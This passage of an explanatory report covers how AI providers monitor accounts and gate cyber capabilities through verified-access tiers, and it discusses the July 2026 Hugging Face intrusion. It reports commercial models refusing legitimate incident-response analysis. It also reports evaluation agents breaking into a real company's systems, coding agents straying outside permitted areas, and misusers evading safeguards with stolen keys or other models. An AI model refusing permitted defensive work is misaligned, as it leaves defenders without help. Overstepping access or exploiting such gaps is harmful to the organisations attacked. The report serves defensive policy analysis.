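Account monitoring also uses thresholds. When an account's activity reaches a defined level of risk, OpenAI may review it automatically, and sometimes a person looks at it too. The company can respond by monitoring the account more closely, applying stricter settings, restricting only the most advanced capabilities, suggesting that the user apply for verified access, or banning the account. It may act in response to a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to combine software flaws into a working attack.

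A graduated response makes sense because each measure costs an innocent user a different amount. If p is the probability that an account belongs to a misuser, B is the harm that a measure would prevent and C is its cost to an innocent user, the measure is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

In the earlier example of a user who sent five suspicious requests, p was 20%. Any measure against that user would have to prevent more than four times as much harm as it would cause to an innocent person. Closer monitoring would easily pass this test, but a ban might not, because it could cut off a whole company from a tool its staff use every day.

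Monitoring also requires the provider to keep records because, like the session-level monitors described earlier, it works by connecting requests. Some business customers had agreements that the provider would store nothing. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It says that it logs every time an employee looks at the data and does not train models on it. For a law firm or a hospital, having another company hold its documents for a month is a significant drawback even if nobody reads them.

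### Three tiers of verified access

Verified access lets a provider treat two people differently when they send the same request. In October 2026 Anthropic replaced a single level of access with three tiers.

| Condition | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration tests and developing tools for them | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
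| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer | None |

An in-house team that applies for Red Team Access must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide evidence of its organisation's security programme and of the team's expertise, such as professional certificates. These requirements provide much better evidence of permission than a claim in a prompt. Anthropic still has to trust what the organisation says about individual tests, but a registered company that lies can lose its access and is easier to trace than an anonymous user. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government.

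Every tier forbids denial-of-service attacks, so the operator in the Talos logs who claimed to be testing a home network would not have been entitled to the tool even as a verified user.

Membership by default covers only an organisation's own systems, so a security company that wants to use Claude to protect its clients needs separate approval for each service. An earlier version of the rules, which Anthropic published the same month, lists reasons an organisation might not get access, including its legal environment and the risk that somebody could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

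Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that schemes like these give AI companies a new kind of power, because they help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. An honest small firm could fail the checks and have to compete with rivals that passed.

### OpenAI's and Google's schemes

OpenAI's Daybreak scheme has two verified tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported on their introduction in August, when many defenders were facing high refusal rates across leading models. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and gives organisations access to specialised models.

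OpenAI tested how much Blue changes what users can do. Astra's completion rate rose from 2.4% with standard safeguards to 92% with Blue on tasks that involved demonstrating how someone could exploit a flaw, which defenders do to find out which flaws are urgent. On simulated attacks, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. But Astra still fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced security requests, so Blue does not remove all restrictions.

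These results show how much an application matters, and how much damage a Blue account could do if it were stolen or held by a dishonest user, since the setting would help an attacker with the same tasks.

By late November, however, OpenAI allowed reduced refusals on Astra only within organisations approved for Daybreak Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra also required Red. Individuals can apply for Blue but generally not for Red, so an independent researcher who passes OpenAI's checks still faces standard safeguards on its strongest models.

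Google also puts Gemini 3.8 Flash's most capable configuration for computer security behind a separate access tier, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's comparison of the leading models.

### Refusals during a real attack

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The company wanted to use AI models to analyse a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the analysis meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and other malicious material.

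Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. With AI, the team completed the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

Anthropic classes log analysis and incident response as benign, so the refusals went against its stated intention. They were unsurprising, because an incident responder's files contain the attacker's commands, and a classifier sees much the same text in an attack as in the response to it. Falling back to Opus, a weaker model, did not solve the problem because Opus has its own safeguards. The student defenders in the cyber defence competition had the same problem with older models. The security company ESET has found that malware can exploit the refusals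 of AI models that defenders use to analyse it.

According to OpenAI, the intruding agents were taking part in one of its security evaluations, not working for a criminal group, when they compromised Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. The incident therefore reveals little about how well safeguards stop misusers, but it is good evidence of how they can hinder a defender in an emergency.

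Verified access could have reduced that problem if Hugging Face had arranged it in advance. Even the two-day target for Anthropic's lowest tier is too slow for a company with intruders in its network. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack. Running the model locally also keeps stolen passwords and other evidence inside the company. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

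### Stolen keys, other providers and open-weight models

Checking a customer's identity does little if someone else is using the account. An access key is a string of characters that lets a program use an account. Anyone who copies the key can usually use the account too, as some of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did.

Providers have tightened the rules for verified users. Anthropic requires members with Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting keys from them, and their software will have to use temporary credentials instead. For its GPT-6 Cyber model, OpenAI accepts requests only from internet addresses that the customer has listed, so a stolen key should not work from the thief's own computer.

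A seven-day limit helps but is not very strict. A key stolen at a random moment would work for another three and a half days on average, and one of the intruders in Anthropic's September report took control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The requirements also cover only members of the special programmes. A thief with an ordinary customer's key faces the standard safeguards, which would not stop most of the scripts discussed here.

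Misusers can also go elsewhere, as one operator in the Talos logs did after repeated refusals. SC Media reported in June that Anthropic predicted other companies could release models as capable as Fable with fewer protections.

Open-weight models are the hardest case because no provider can monitor or ban their users. Hugging Face benefited from this lack of control when its staff used an open-weight model to analyse an attack. But an attacker could also use that model, and no access tier could let the staff in while keeping attackers out.

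Safeguards on commercial models can still keep the strongest tools away from some misusers while the best open-weight models remain less capable than the leading closed ones, giving defenders time to fix flaws first. The benefit is smallest for simple scripts, which weaker models can already write. Stricter refusals of file-copying scripts would inconvenience honest users of commercial models, while thieves would still have plenty of alternatives.

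### Defences that do not depend on the model

A company can protect its files without knowing whether an AI model wrote a script, most simply by limiting permissions. The accounting firm can cancel an employee's password on their last day, which would stop the former employee's copying script regardless of what any AI provider decided. It can also give each current employee access only to the folders they need, so that one stolen password exposes less.

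The same principle applies to the firm's own coding agents. An agent that makes nightly backups needs to read one folder and write to one storage account, but it doesn't need to delete files or open the payroll system. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, most participants with AI strayed outside the permitted area. A network that blocked access to everything else would have prevented this without relying on the agent or its user to stay within the limits.

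A victim's own monitoring can catch an intruder who already has access. Hugging Face's system, which uses AI to sort security warnings, detected the July intrusion by connecting several signals. The intruders had spread through several internal systems over a weekend, so the company changed its alerts to make sure a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day. It also replaced the affected passwords and keys, rebuilt the compromised machines and tightened controls on what can run on its systems.

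These monitors raise false alarms too, but the victim has information that an AI provider lacks. Suppose the accounting firm makes 10,000 uploads a month, 20 of which go to addresses that are not on its approved list, and one of those 20 is a theft. An alert for unlisted addresses would be right only 5% of the time, which is worse than the low threshold in the first example. But the firm would have only 20 alerts a month, and staff could check most of them by asking a colleague whether they had meant to send the files.
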